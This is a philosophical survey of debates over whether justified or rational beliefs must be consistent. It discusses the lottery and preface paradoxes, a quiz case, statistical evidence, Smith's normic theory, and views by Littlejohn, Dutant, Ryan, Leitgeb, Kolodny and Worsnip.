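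Easwaran has to assume that W, the penalty for a false belief, is at least as great as R, the reward for a true one. Otherwise a person could gain by believing both that the number of ducks is even and that it is odd. This seems fair, since someone who scored her beliefs that way would care little about the truth.

The argument also supports a limited form of *closure*, the principle that a person is justified in believing what follows from what she is justified in believing. Suppose q follows from p, and she believes p but not q. Replacing her belief in p with a belief in q would never lower her score, and would raise it if q were true and p false. So she should believe what follows from any single belief. The argument does not show that she should believe what follows from several beliefs together, as Kyburg's rule would require.

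A defender of consistency can object that adding up the scores begs the question, because if the value of a set of beliefs is just the sum of the values of its members, consistency can't have any value of its own. Easwaran acknowledges that in his model, consistency and evidence matter only to the extent that truth can explain why they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* mentions philosophers who value other things besides truth, such as how informative beliefs are or how well they explain one another. Someone might similarly value consistency and deduct points for its absence.

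But a simple penalty for inconsistency would lead to bad advice. Dropping one answer at random lowers Anita's average score by only 0.9, so with any penalty greater than that, she should drop one and keep the other 99. Dropping one at random already looked like a mistake on Harman's principles, and defenders of consistency don't want her to do it either. They need a reason for her to give up many good beliefs, and it is hard to see how a concern for accuracy could provide one. Easwaran makes a fuller case for tolerating inconsistency in joint work with Branden Fitelson.

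### Evidence that is only statistical

In *The Lockean Thesis*, Silva lists merely statistical evidence, alongside the lottery and the preface, as a problem for the threshold view. In the standard example, a hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when all but one attack a guard. One of the hundred is now on trial, and we know nothing else about him. The probability that he took part is 0.99, but it seems unreasonable to blame him.

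Littlejohn contrasts this with a letter from your Aunt Agnes, who writes that she saw Uncle Vic join in. If you trust her, you may well blame Vic, or at least be disappointed in him. But Agnes could be mistaken, and her letter might make his guilt less probable than the numbers in the yard would. The threshold view seems to get this wrong, because it implies that if the letter is enough for belief, the stronger statistical evidence is enough too.

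Dutant and Littlejohn add that, in the prison case, you can be sure that you are not in a position to know whether the man is guilty. The threshold view would then allow you to believe "He did it, but I couldn't know whether he did", which is a strange thing to believe.

Some philosophers reply that the moral stakes raise the threshold. Thinking badly of someone is a serious matter, so perhaps a probability of 0.99 isn't high enough. Dutant and Littlejohn answer with an example of 400 caged rabbits, all but one of which have spots. One of the rabbits has knocked over the food bowl. The probability that the culprit has spots is 0.9975, but they think that we are still not convinced that the plain rabbit is innocent. We don't owe rabbits the benefit of the doubt, so moral stakes can't explain this. The example is less compelling than the prison, though, since some people will readily believe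 that a spotted rabbit did it.

Foley's reply is better. He thinks the book and the lottery differ in what people can know, not in what it is rational for them to believe. He could say that blame also requires more than belief. On this view, it is rational to believe the man in the yard is guilty, because he almost certainly is, but we should not blame him until we know. This answer is hard to refute, partly because people use the word "believe" for more than one attitude.

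### Littlejohn's letters

Littlejohn allows that there may be more than one kind of belief. Some philosophers defend a weak kind, on which believing something is just having it as one's best guess. If Venus Williams has a 40% chance of winning a tournament and nobody else has more than 10%, it is natural to say "I think Venus will win", although she probably won't. Defenders of this view say that such beliefs don't lead to inconsistency, because a person is always answering one question at a time and has one best answer to it.

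But a fan who guesses that Venus has won is not yet *pleased* that she has won, because the matter isn't settled in the fan's mind. Littlejohn is interested in the attitude that settles it, which is also the one that turns fear into grief. A letter can make this stronger attitude rational, but statistics like those in the prison-yard case can't. So he can't defend the owner of the visitors' book by appealing to a threshold. He has to show that all the entries, including the last, can be worth believing in the stronger sense.

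His main argument uses a version of the same case in which you receive 100 letters over time, each from a relative you trust and each reporting a different death. You believe each letter and grieve. You know that letters can be wrong, and you give each report a 0.95 probability of being true, so you expect five to be false on average. Littlejohn argues that anyone who isn't a sceptic must allow you to go on believing the letters, because if expecting some mistakes were enough to stop you, you could have hardly any beliefs.

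Now a reliable source tells you that exactly one of the letters is wrong. This raises the probability that each letter is accurate from 0.95 to 0.99. If you could rationally believe them all before, Littlejohn asks, why not now? Dutant and Littlejohn make the same point with a quiz of 200 questions. You would rather keep your answers knowing that one is wrong than keep them when you should expect nine to be wrong, but even then you would rather keep them than suspend judgement about everything.

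The figures make this awkward for defenders of consistency. If the letters are independent, the probability that at least one is false was already about 0.994 before the source spoke. Defenders have to say that going from 0.994 to certainty makes it irrational to believe the letters, even though each is now a fifth as likely to be wrong. They can reply that what matters is that you now believe outright that there is a mistake, not the odds. Littlejohn is not well placed to object, because he has just argued that odds alone don't make belief rational. But defenders still have to explain why this one belief should make it irrational to believe the letters.

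In Smith's legal analogy, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one of them paid. Smith thinks a court should not convict all 100, because that would amount to deliberately convicting an innocent person, even if nobody knows which one. Believing all the letters would likewise mean knowingly believing something false.

Littlejohn replies that it can make a moral difference whether we know *who* will suffer. Suppose we can destroy a deadly comet with a missile or a laser. The missile will cost a man called Bob his arm. The laser will release dust that kills one random person among 40 million Californians. If we compare only the complaints of individuals, Bob's is stronger than any Californian's. Each Californian's risk is tiny, although one of them is certain to die. Littlejohn doesn't endorse this way of thinking about morality, but he thinks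 many philosophers accept something like it for beliefs, which they call the *separateness of propositions*. On this view, we should compare believing each letter with suspending judgement about it, and facts about the collection matter only if they change that comparison.

The comet example may weaken Littlejohn's case, since many people will think that a certain death matters more than the loss of an arm. But he doesn't need the example, because adding up the harms and comparing individuals give different answers there, while for Anita's answers the two methods agree. Keeping all her answers also gives the best total. The courtroom differs from Anita's case because convicting 99 guilty people doesn't make up for punishing an innocent one, whereas 99 true beliefs about general knowledge can easily make up for a false one.

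### Believing what one probably knows

Littlejohn and Dutant, in *Knowledge and Prizes*, grant that the threshold view fits plausible claims about how rational people pursue their aims. They want a theory that keeps this advantage without allowing lottery beliefs. In *What is rational belief?*, they propose changing the aim, so that a belief is good if it amounts to knowledge and bad if it doesn't, even if it is true. On their view, it is rational to believe something if and only if one's information makes it sufficiently likely that one can know it.

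On Easwaran's scoring, a person now gains R only for knowledge and loses W for any other belief. Nobody can know before the draw that ticket 7 will lose, so anyone who believes it is sure to lose W, although the belief is almost certainly true. The same applies to believing that the man in the yard is guilty. But the probability that Anita knows any given one of her answers is about 0.99, so she can keep them all and believe the quizmaster as well.

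The limit on the size of inconsistent sets also applies to this theory. A person can only know what is true, so a proposition can't be more likely to be known than to be true. Since Dutant and Littlejohn say a belief is rational only if it is more likely than not to be knowledge, nobody can rationally believe both a proposition and its negation.

Dutant and Littlejohn, in *Defeaters as Indicators of Ignorance*, apply the same idea to evidence that undermines a belief. Such evidence makes it irrational to keep the belief when it leaves too little chance that one can know the belief is true. News of a single mistake makes it irrational for Binh and Charis, who have one answer each, to keep believing their answers, but it does not make this irrational for Anita.

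The theory gives less support to the author with 300 claims. His only reason for believing that there is an error may be the calculation that gave 0.951, which looks a lot like the statistics about the prison yard. Littlejohn suggests that testimony can justify believing outright that there is a mistake, but that this kind of evidence might not, even when one should expect several. Littlejohn could therefore share Smith's doubts about the modest preface while disagreeing with him about the quiz. Rational inconsistency would then be less common than the threshold view implies.

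Dutant and Littlejohn accept a rather odd consequence of the theory, that people may sometimes know things it is not rational for them to believe. Alice, for example, insists that she knows no history, but when pressed for the year in which William the Conqueror landed, she answers 1066. She seems to have known the date all along. Given her information, however, it was unlikely that she knew it, so by the theory's standard it wasn't rational for her to believe it. This counts against the theory, though perhaps only a little, since the example is strange on any theory.

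The theory also depends on whether Anita still knows that Sacramento is the capital of California after the quizmaster has spoken. If his report destroyed her knowledge of every answer, the probability that she knows any of them would be zero, and she should give them all up. Dutant and Littlejohn agree with Foley that the knowledge survives. This seems right, because a mistake about some other topic is unrelated to how she learned about Sacramento. But they recognise that Smith might disagree, since he thinks the report takes away her justification for answers with similar support.

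## The case that justified beliefs must be consistent

Smith, like the evidentialists, ties justification to evidence, but he thinks high probability is the wrong standard. His *normic theory* implies the *consistency principle*, the claim that the propositions a person is justified in believing always form a consistent set. On this theory, the quizmaster's report takes away Anita's justification for at least one of her answers, and perhaps for all 100.

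### Normal worlds

Suppose you walk into a room and one wall looks red. If the wall isn't red, there must be some explanation for why it looks red, such as a hidden red lamp or a hallucination. In *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, Smith (2020) contrasts this with a ticket in a 100-ticket lottery. If the ticket wins, its owner may be amazed, but the win needs no explanation, because some ticket had to win.

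Smith calls a situation *abnormal* if it would need a special explanation, whether or not it is rare. A driver who says "That's not normal" when the car won't start means that something must be wrong with it. Evidence *normically* supports a proposition if, given the evidence, it would be abnormal for the proposition to be false. According to the theory, people are justified in believing exactly what their evidence normically supports.

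Smith ranks possible worlds (complete ways things could be) by how much explanation they would need, with those that need less counting as more normal. On this account, a person is justified in believing a proposition if and only if it is true in all the most normal worlds where her evidence holds. The consistency principle follows because everything she is justified in believing is true together in each of those worlds. Kyburg's rule about joining beliefs also follows, since if p and q are each true in all the most normal worlds, so is "p and q".

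Smith also defends the rule without mentioning worlds. If someone filling in a truth table writes "true" under each of several propositions, we would say that she believes they are all true. If she then hesitated over the column for their conjunction, we would suspect that she didn't understand truth tables. Ryan, in *The Epistemic Virtues of Consistency*, adds that joining beliefs can strengthen them. If someone believes that she is in an airport, that a plane is taking off and that she hears a loud noise, her beliefs support one another. These are good points about short lists, but a defender of the threshold view can accept them, because on that view the rule usually works for a few very probable beliefs and fails for hundreds.

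In the lottery case, it is equally normal for any ticket to win. The most normal worlds therefore include one where ticket 7 wins, so nobody is justified in believing that ticket 7 will lose, only that it is very likely to lose.

In the preface case, the author has checked every claim in the book. If there were an error, it would be in some particular claim, and there would have to be an explanation of how that claim went wrong despite the check. A book without errors would need no special explanation, however improbable it is, because every check could simply have worked. The author is therefore justified in believing that errors are likely, but not in believing that there are any.

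This verdict has a drawback that Smith calls serious. If the author is justified in believing each claim, Kyburg's rule makes him justified in believing them all together, and so in believing that the book has no errors. For the author with 300 independent claims, the probability of this was only about 0.049. Smith thinks it is unclear whether accepting this consequence is worse than giving up the rule. But the author is also justified in believing that the book very probably contains an error. By the same rule, he is then justified in believing "This book very probably contains an error, but it doesn't," which a sensible author seems unlikely to write in a preface.

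### Which beliefs lose their justification

Smith can't treat the quiz the same way, because the quizmaster has told Anita that there is a mistake. Backes (2017), in *A bitter pill for closure*, used a similar case against the many-premise form of closure. In it, you learn that someone slipped you a pill that made a small proportion of your recent beliefs false, although you were justified in forming each one. To keep closure, Smith has to say that such news *defeats* some of the beliefs, meaning it removes their justification, and he has to say which ones.

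Smith's answer starts with an example. At a drinks party, you try to impress an eminent primatologist with three claims about primates, one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, one from a newspaper and one from a conversation. She replies that something you just said is wrong, but another guest takes her away before she can explain. Smith thinks you may give up the claim from the conversation and keep the other two. Her remark counts equally against all three, but that claim had the weakest support to begin with.

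He generalizes this as the *principle of differential defeat*. If you are justified in believing each of several propositions, and learn only that at least one of them is false, you lose justification for the least justified of them and keep it for the rest. The normic theory implies this principle. Suppose that, of the three claims, the one from the conversation would need the least explanation if it were false. Then in the most normal worlds where at least one claim is false, only that claim is false. The other two are true in all of those worlds, so you are still justified in believing them.

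The quizmaster's report is more specific, since he says that *exactly* one answer is wrong. Smith handles this with the one-premise form of closure:

1. Before the report, Anita is justified in believing that her first answer is right. It follows that her first answer is not her only mistake, so she is justified in believing that too. The same goes for the other 99 answers.
2. She now has 100 justified propositions of the form "answer n is not my only mistake". The quizmaster's report implies that one of these is false.
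3. By differential defeat, she loses justification for the least justified of these propositions.
4. If she is no longer justified in believing "answer 1 is not my only mistake", she can't be justified in believing answer 1 either, because answer 1 implies it.

Whether she keeps her justification for an answer thus depends on how good her evidence is that it is not the *only* mistake. She can stay justified in believing answers 6 and 23, although the evidence for each is weak, because her evidence that they are either both right or both wrong is also strong evidence that neither is the only mistake. But if all 100 answers are independent and equally well supported, they tie for the weakest evidence of not being the only mistake, and she loses justification for every one.

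If just one answer is the least justified, the result is odd in a different way. Anita is still justified in believing the other 99 answers, and she knows that there is exactly one mistake, so by Kyburg's rule she is justified in believing that the remaining answer is *wrong*. Suppose that her answers are independent, and that before the report 99 of them each had a 0.995 probability of being right and one had a probability of 0.95. After the report, the probability that the least probable answer is the mistake is only about 0.096. If that answer was also the least justified, the normic theory allows her to believe that it is wrong even though it is about 90% likely to be right.

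Smith does not discuss this example, but he considers a belief that is only slightly better justified than others. He suggests that justification may come in steps, each representing a substantial difference, so small differences in probability need not matter. This would make such cases rarer but would not remove them all, since an answer ten times as likely to be wrong as any other might well be a step below the others.

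Smith's theory also gives him a reply to Littlejohn, who argued that learning that exactly one letter is false is good news for someone who expected five false letters. Francesco Praolini, another critic of closure, makes the same objection about errors in a book. Smith answers that if closure is true, the author was justified in believing that there were no errors, so the news is worse than he was entitled to expect. This reply is consistent with the rest of the theory, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that a person expecting five false letters isn't justified in believing that they are all true.

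### The truth-teller and the liar

Although Smith thinks that Anita has lost justification for some or all of her answers, he concedes that it is rational for her to keep believing them. He explains this by adapting an old puzzle. There are two men in a room, and Anita knows that one always tells the truth and the other always lies. A reliable friend has told her that the man on the right is the truth-teller. She then overhears someone ask the man on the right whether the other man would claim to be the truth-teller. He answers, "No."

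Only the liar could answer "No." Either man would say yes if asked whether he is the truth-teller, and the truth-teller would report this correctly. Anita's evidence now rules out what her friend told her, so she is no longer justified in believing it. But she needs time to work this out. If she dropped the belief immediately, she would be acting on a hunch, and if someone asked her at that moment to point to the truth-teller, she should still point to the man on the right.

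Smith calls this *opaque defeat*. Anita's belief stops being justified when she hears the answer, but it is rational for her to keep it until she has had time to think. Here, whether the belief is justified depends on how it fits her evidence, while keeping it is rational if no other option open to her is better, even if all her options are bad.

In the quiz, by contrast, Anita sees the inconsistency straight away but can't tell which answers have lost their justification. If she dropped all of them or a random few, she would be giving up beliefs for no good reason. Smith thinks this is a fault, just as forming a belief for no good reason is. Keeping every answer is also a fault, because some of them are unjustified, but it may be the lesser one.

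This may leave little of the case for consistency. Dutant and Littlejohn use "justified" and "rational" interchangeably, and their main claim about the quiz was that Anita can rationally keep her answers. Smith now agrees with that claim and accepts that it can be rational to hold beliefs you know cannot all be true.

But he has not simply changed the subject, because the puzzle about the two men shows that everyone needs a distinction like his. When Anita hears "No", the probability that the man on the right is the truth-teller falls to zero, so the threshold view also implies that her belief is no longer justified. If it is still reasonable for her to hold that belief for a minute, a belief can be reasonable without being justified. So even if it is reasonable for Anita to keep her quiz answers, they may not be justified, and the quiz alone can't refute the consistency principle.

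Smith's view also differs from the threshold view about what Anita should do next. He draws on the philosopher Julia Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, which separates *terminal* attitudes, which people form as conclusions of their reasoning, from *transitional* ones, which they form along the way. Staffel argues that if someone learns she may have reasoned badly, her belief may no longer be justified as a conclusion but may still be justified as a provisional step. Smith thinks Anita's answers should become transitional. She can rely on them for now, but she should try to find the mistake, for example by asking the quizmaster or looking things up. On the threshold view, she could regard the matter as closed.

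Smith thinks that this favours his theory, because it would be complacent of Anita to be perfectly content with her inconsistent beliefs. She probably would be dissatisfied, but anyone who cares about being right has a reason to look for a known mistake, including someone who accepts the threshold view. On Easwaran's scoring, finding and dropping the one wrong answer would raise her score from 90 to 99. So her dissatisfaction doesn't show that her other answers have become unjustified.

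The idea that Anita needs time resembles Harman's exception for people too busy to repair an inconsistency. The bookkeeper was a problem for Harman because she could instantly suspend judgement about both totals. Smith can say that suspending judgement without a good reason is also a fault, but the bookkeeper may have a good reason. If her evidence for the two totals is equally strong, it is obvious that neither is more likely to be wrong, so on Smith's principles she should stop believing both.

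Littlejohn's letters are the same situation on a larger scale. Suppose you know that all 100 relatives are equally reliable, that they wrote independently, and that you have no other evidence about the deaths. When you learn that exactly one letter is wrong, you can easily see that no letter is a better candidate for the error than any other. If Smith is right about differential defeat, you have lost justification for believing any of them, and you are in a position to know it. You should then stop believing that any particular relative is dead, although 99 of them are.

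Smith accepts this kind of result for the quiz. He says that if Anita correctly worked out that her answers were independent and equally supported, she would be obliged to give them all up. He adds that she has no duty to try to work this out, and that she would almost certainly find new evidence before she finished. This is plausible for 100 questions about geography and history, but the letters require no such work. His distinction between justified and rational belief therefore answers the objection from the quiz better than the objection from the letters.

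### Inconsistencies that a person knows about

Ryan's *Rational Belief in the Impossible* differs in ruling out inconsistent beliefs only when the believer knows they are inconsistent, as Anita does. Ryan uses "justified" and "rational" interchangeably, as Dutant and Littlejohn do, and so can't say that Anita's answers have become unjustified but are still rational.

In Ryan's main argument, a lottery ticket-holder called Monty correctly believes that his ticket will lose. Almost everyone agrees that he doesn't *know* this. His belief is true, and he has not been misled by a false clue or saved by a coincidence, so Ryan concludes that he must lack justification. Foley would disagree, because he thinks knowledge requires something that rational belief does not, but he then has to say what else Monty lacks.

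Ryan's second argument supposes that Monty is justified in believing of each of the million tickets that it will lose. He also knows that one will win. By ruling out tickets 1 to 999,999 in turn, he would become justified in believing that the last ticket will win, which is absurd. But this argument needs a rule much like the one Kyburg rejected. Ruling out one more ticket barely changes the probability that the winner is among those left, but after 999,999 steps that probability has fallen from 1 to one in a million. Anyone who refuses to join a million beliefs together will therefore reject this chain of steps too.

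Ryan proposes the *avoid falsity principle* to explain what is wrong in such cases. It applies to "competing" beliefs, meaning beliefs that were each reasonable until new evidence cast doubt on them as a group. If a person has good reason to think that at least one of them is false, or is justified in suspending judgement about whether one is, she isn't justified in believing any of them.

The principle doesn't always affect every belief that might be wrong. If fifty blue tickets are much more likely to win than the rest, only the beliefs about blue tickets compete, and Monty may still believe that the other tickets will lose. Presumably Anita could also keep any answers clearly safer than the others.

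But the principle makes it hard for a long book's author to be justified in believing anything in it. In Ryan's terms, a person has "good reason" to believe something if her evidence supports it more than it supports its negation. Errors in the author's earlier books seem to give him good reason, in this sense, to think that the new book contains one. If so, he isn't justified in believing any of the competing claims, even if his evidence is far too weak to justify an outright belief that there is an error. To escape the second part of the principle, he would also have to be justified in believing that the book has no errors, a consequence that Smith admits is a drawback.

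In earlier work, Ryan considers a report that a book contains a mistake. According to Smith, she holds that the author should dismiss the report if he really is justified in believing every claim in the book. Smith would allow this only if the report is less well supported than the book's weakest claim. His view is more reasonable, because it would be hard for Anita to dismiss a report of a mistake from someone who has marked her answers against an answer sheet.

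### Whether this leads to scepticism

Littlejohn thinks suspending judgement about all the answers or letters would be too sceptical. Foley objects more broadly to Ryan's view of the lottery. He says the evidence that a ticket will lose is at least as strong as the evidence that there is still furniture in the room you just left. If we give up the first belief, we should apparently give up the second, along with most of what we believe.

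Ryan answers that in the lottery we know some ticket will win, whereas we normally have no reason to think our furniture will disappear. To make the cases alike, she imagines a couple whose therapist tells them that on one of the next million days, without warning, the husband will throw all the furniture out of the window. Ryan thinks the couple would then not be justified in believing, of any particular day, that the furniture will stay in place.

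This answers Foley's general charge well, because most people never receive such a warning. The verdict on the couple is less convincing. A million days is more than 2,700 years, and it seems reasonable for them to keep believing that the sofa will still be there this evening.

Car theft is a more realistic test. Parking in a neighbourhood with many thefts is a bit like entering a lottery, because each car has a small chance of being stolen. Ryan replies that we rarely know that a thief has taken a car like ours in every relevant way, including the street, the time of day and the locks. When we do know this, she thinks we should believe only that our own car is probably safe. She says the same about a car park with 100 similar cars, from which one disappears half the time. The chance that yours has gone is then 0.5%, and many people would simply believe that it was still there.

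Backes raised a similar objection to Smith in a separate paper about the normic theory. Helen owns an apartment in New York and reads that a fire has gutted an apartment in the city. The report would explain how she could have lost hers, so the normic theory might seem to make her belief that she still has an apartment unjustified. Smith replies that she probably knows her apartment has safety measures that many others lack, such as a sprinkler system. A fire in someone else's apartment would then need less explanation than a fire in hers. But he accepts that she may lose her justification if her apartment is among the most vulnerable in New York. This is harder to accept in a large city, where some apartment may well have burned on any given day, because owners of the least safe apartments would often be unjustified in believing that they still had a home.

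Smith is more comfortable with two other cases. In one, you learn that one of the cereal boxes on a supermarket shelf is empty. He thinks you are no longer justified in believing that a particular box contains cereal unless you pick it up or look inside. In the other, Helen, who is allergic to peanuts, has ordered a brownie labelled "peanut free" when she reads that a contaminated bag of flour has reached the city's bakeries. Smith thinks she should stop believing the label. He compares her case with one from 2018, when Australian shops cleared strawberries from their shelves even though only a few of the millions sold each week had needles in them.

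The consequences of a mistake could explain these precautions. If the bag had contained a different brand of ordinary flour, few people would stop believing that their brownie contained the baker's usual flour, although the chance of a mistake would be the same. The cereal boxes are a better example for Smith, since little is at stake, but a shopper can check a box just by lifting it. On his theory, the verdict should also be the same for ten boxes and a million, provided that every box is equally likely to be the empty one. Yet suspending judgement is reasonable with ten boxes and looks like an overreaction with a million, a difference the threshold view can explain.

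The consistency principle therefore does not lead to scepticism about most ordinary beliefs, because people rarely learn that a large set of equally supported beliefs contains a mistake. When they do learn this, the principle requires them to give up too many of those beliefs.

### Beliefs that depend on the question

Some theories keep the consistency principle but make belief depend on the question a person is considering. Smith mentions two examples, one by Hannes Leitgeb and another by Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow. In Leitgeb's *stability theory*, everything a person believes, taken together, must have a probability that stays above one half whatever she learns that is compatible with it. (The threshold can also be higher.)

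Suppose Anita is considering the question "Which of my answers is wrong?" There are 100 possibilities, each with a probability of 0.01. If she believes that her answer about Sacramento is right, she rules out one of them. But she might learn that the mistake is either in that answer or in her answer about the Wars of the Roses. This information is compatible with her belief, yet it would lower the belief's probability to one half. The belief is therefore not stable, and the same reasoning applies to every other answer, so she should not rule out any possibility.

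Now suppose she is considering only whether Sacramento is the capital of California. There are two possible answers, "yes" with a probability of 0.99 and "no" with a probability of 0.01. Nothing she could learn about this question that is compatible with "yes" would make "yes" less probable, so she can believe it. She can also believe each of her other answers when she considers it separately.

On the view that belief is just a best guess, belief similarly depends on the question. Venus Williams was the best guess about who would win the tournament, but Littlejohn points out that if the question is whether Venus or somebody else will win, the best guess is somebody else.

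This avoids some of the scepticism, since Anita can keep her belief about Sacramento when she is planning a trip to California. But it also means she should stop believing it when she wonders which answer was wrong, even though she has learned nothing new about California. And if she goes through the quiz one question at a time, she can believe all 100 answers in turn, and then believe the quizmaster when she considers how many she got right. Her beliefs about each question are consistent, but the beliefs she holds over the afternoon cannot all be true.

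## Whether consistency is a demand separate from following the evidence

Smith and the evidentialists disagree about whether Anita's 101 beliefs can all be justified, but both judge the beliefs by what her evidence supports. Other philosophers think consistency is a separate demand. On their view, Anita could follow her evidence perfectly and still be irrational, because her beliefs cannot all be true.

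The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes two kinds of rationality. *Substantive rationality* is a matter of responding well to one's reasons, which for beliefs usually means evidence. *Structural rationality* is a matter of having attitudes that fit together. Someone who believes in astrology is substantively irrational because of the evidence against it, even if all her beliefs are consistent. Someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs is structurally irrational, and we can tell this without knowing anything about her cooking. (Writers on this subject call any attitudes that clash "incoherent", which is a wider use of the word than the one about credences.)

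### Explaining consistency by evidence

Niko Kolodny denies that consistency is a separate demand, and in *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008) he calls the belief in such demands the "Myth of Formal Coherence". According to Daoust's *Consistency, Obligations, and Accuracy-Dominance Vindications* (2020), Kolodny thinks we should decide what to believe by whether it is likely to be true, and consistency alone doesn't make a person's beliefs any likelier to be true. Daoust replies that we can still have a reason to avoid believing both p and not-p, since on a scoring system like Easwaran's a person always does better by believing neither than by believing both. But a reason to avoid that combination doesn't yet show that we have a reason to be consistent in general.

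Kolodny still has to explain why believing both p and not-p seems irrational. *Reductive evidentialism* offers an explanation that mentions only evidence. Shoaibi (2023), in *Reductive Evidentialism and the Normativity of Logic*, derives it from two premises:

1. If a person has sufficient evidence that p, she lacks sufficient evidence that not-p.
2. A person is rationally permitted to believe something only if she has sufficient evidence for it.

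Suppose someone believes both p and not-p. If she lacks sufficient evidence for p, then by the second premise she may not believe p. If she has sufficient evidence for p, then by the first premise she lacks it for not-p, so she may not believe not-p. Either way, she holds a belief without sufficient evidence. Logic matters here only because it limits what evidence can support, much as the laws of chemistry did in Harman's comparison.

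In *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), Benjamin Kiesewetter applies the same strategy to other clashes between attitudes. Worsnip (2018) explains the strategy's appeal in a review of the book. Kiesewetter thinks that having inconsistent beliefs is always irrational, that there is no reason to be consistent for its own sake, and that rationality can't demand something we have no reason to do. These claims seem to conflict, but they can all be true if anyone with inconsistent beliefs is guaranteed to have at least one that her evidence doesn't support.

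Suppose someone believes p and "if p then q", but also believes not-q. To show that this person has misread her evidence, Shoaibi adds the premise that anyone with sufficient evidence for each of two propositions has sufficient evidence for whatever follows from them together. If this held for any number of propositions, every inconsistent set of beliefs would contain an unsupported one.

This extension fails in the preface case. A writer who makes 300 independent claims can have sufficient evidence for each of them without having sufficient evidence that they are all true, so the argument gives him no reason against believing that at least one is false. Shoaibi knows about this problem and restricts the premise to two propositions. Even the restricted premise is too strong on the threshold view. If the threshold is 0.95, a person can rationally believe each of two independent claims that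 have a probability of 0.96, but not that both are true, because the probability of that is only about 0.92.

Reductive evidentialists who accept the threshold view don't need the extra premise, because a high threshold already rules out small inconsistent sets. The cook has only three beliefs, so her evidence can't support them all. This explanation works only for small sets, which fits most people's reactions fairly well, since hardly anyone would defend the cook and many would defend Anita. But it falls short of what Kiesewetter wanted, because it allows some inconsistent beliefs to be rational.

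### Two people with the same evidence

Shoaibi mainly objects to the first premise. He borrows an example from Miriam Schoenfield about a woman who grew up in a religious community and believes in God after thinking hard about the arguments. The woman then learns that if she had grown up elsewhere, she would have rejected the same arguments and become an atheist. Schoenfield thinks belief and atheism can both be rational responses to this evidence, because people can have different standards for judging evidence. If so, the evidence alone doesn't rule out either belief, and the first premise is false as it stands.

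A reductive evidentialist could say instead that no *single* standard counts the same evidence as sufficient for both p and not-p. Shoaibi grants that a person should use only one standard at a time, since there is something wrong with double standards whatever one thinks about logic. But he asks why one standard couldn't count the evidence as sufficient for both beliefs. If the reason is that logic forbids such a standard, then logic imposes a requirement of its own, which reductive evidentialists deny.

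A reductive evidentialist seems to have a better answer. Suppose a standard consists of a way of judging how probable claims are on the evidence and a threshold, above one half, for believing them. The believer and the atheist can differ on both. But for each of them, the probabilities of p and not-p add up to 1, so p and not-p can't both reach the threshold. If Shoaibi asks why standards should work like this, the evidentialist can reply that standards are meant to pick out what is likely to be true, and exactly one of p and not-p is true.

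Shoaibi rejects any answer that relies on the guarantee of a false belief, because he thinks the view is meant to explain that guarantee. But the view has to explain why believing both p and not-p is *irrational*. That they can't both be true is a fact of logic, which anyone may use. The guarantee can't be the whole answer, though, since Anita is also guaranteed to have a false belief. The relevant difference is that when someone believes both p and not-p, half of those beliefs are false.

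A similar objection about credences is harder to answer. Worsnip imagines evidence that permits any credence in p from 0.64 to 0.65, and so any credence in not-p from 0.35 to 0.36. If someone has a credence of 0.64 in p and 0.35 in not-p, the evidence permits each credence, but together they are incoherent because they add up to 0.99 instead of 1. A reductive evidentialist could reply that evidence permits whole sets of credences, and never a set that breaks the laws of probability. This is plausible, but it makes coherence part of the account of what evidence permits, when that account was supposed to explain why coherence matters.

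### Evidence that misleads about itself

Alex Worsnip is a *dualist*, meaning he thinks that following the evidence and being coherent are separate demands. In *The Conflict of Evidence and Coherence* (2018), he argues that they can conflict. In his example, a young detective named Mabel and her great-aunt, Miss Marple, search a mansion for clues to a murder. The clues don't point to anyone. But Miss Marple, who is famously good at assessing evidence, makes a rare mistake and tells Mabel that the clues support believing the vicar did it.

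According to Worsnip, Mabel's evidence may now support the belief that *her evidence supports the vicar's guilt*, but not the belief that *the vicar is guilty*. If she follows her evidence, she will think it requires her to believe the vicar is guilty, but she won't believe it. Worsnip counts this as a clear failure of structural rationality.

In a later paper, *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited*, he explains how the two could differ by imagining an infallible oracle who speaks only about what one's evidence supports. If the oracle says that the evidence supports the vicar's guilt, one can be certain that it does, but not that the vicar is guilty, because evidence can mislead. Miss Marple isn't infallible, but her remark also bears more directly on what the evidence supports than on who did it.

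Suppose that, given what Miss Marple said, the probability that the clues support the vicar's guilt is 0.96. If they do, the probability that he is guilty is also 0.96, and if they don't, it is 0.2. The probability that he is guilty is then 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.2, or about 0.93. With a threshold of 0.95 for belief, Mabel should believe that the clues support his guilt, but she shouldn't believe that he is guilty.

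This isn't quite a conflict yet, because Mabel could consistently think that the clues support his guilt but that her *total* evidence, which includes the chance that Miss Marple is wrong, does not. Worsnip needs a version of the case in which her total evidence is misleading about what it supports. He admits that it is hard to show conclusively that the original story is such a case, but he expects that some version of it will be.

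Worsnip's view of how to resolve such conflicts has changed. *Can Worsnip's Strategy Solve the Puzzle of Misleading Higher-Order Apparent Evidence?* (Silva 2018) describes the earlier paper as reserving the word "rationality" for coherence and treating following the evidence as a different kind of achievement, so that rationality never made conflicting demands. Silva objects that rationality also requires people to respond to their evidence as it appears to them. A doctor who has good reason to think that a pill would kill her patient is rational to withhold it, even if it would in fact cure him. But evidence as it appears to someone can also be misleading about itself, so the conflict returns. The objection seems right, and Worsnip's later paper counts both coherence and following the evidence as demands of rationality.

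That paper also argues that Mabel should be coherent. She can't know that her evidence misleads her about what it supports, because once she knew, it would no longer mislead her. This excuses her for not following it perfectly, but she has no excuse for ignoring her own conclusion about what it supports. Worsnip adds that she couldn't suspend judgement about the vicar for the right reasons while thinking that, given her evidence, she shouldn't. He concludes that there is a good sense in which she ought to believe that the vicar did it. Some philosophers reject the demand for coherence that leads to this conclusion. Claire Field argues in *Embracing Incoherence* that rationality sometimes requires a mismatch between what a person believes and what she believes she ought to believe.

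### Whether evidence and coherence can come apart

Declan Smithies argues in *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence* that following the evidence and being consistent are a single demand. On this view, how strongly evidence supports a conclusion depends on the evidence and on the rules of evidential support, which already include the laws of logic and probability. A person who proportions her beliefs to her evidence will therefore be coherent. This avoids the difficulty about credences that add up to 0.99, since Smithies openly treats coherence as part of evidential support.

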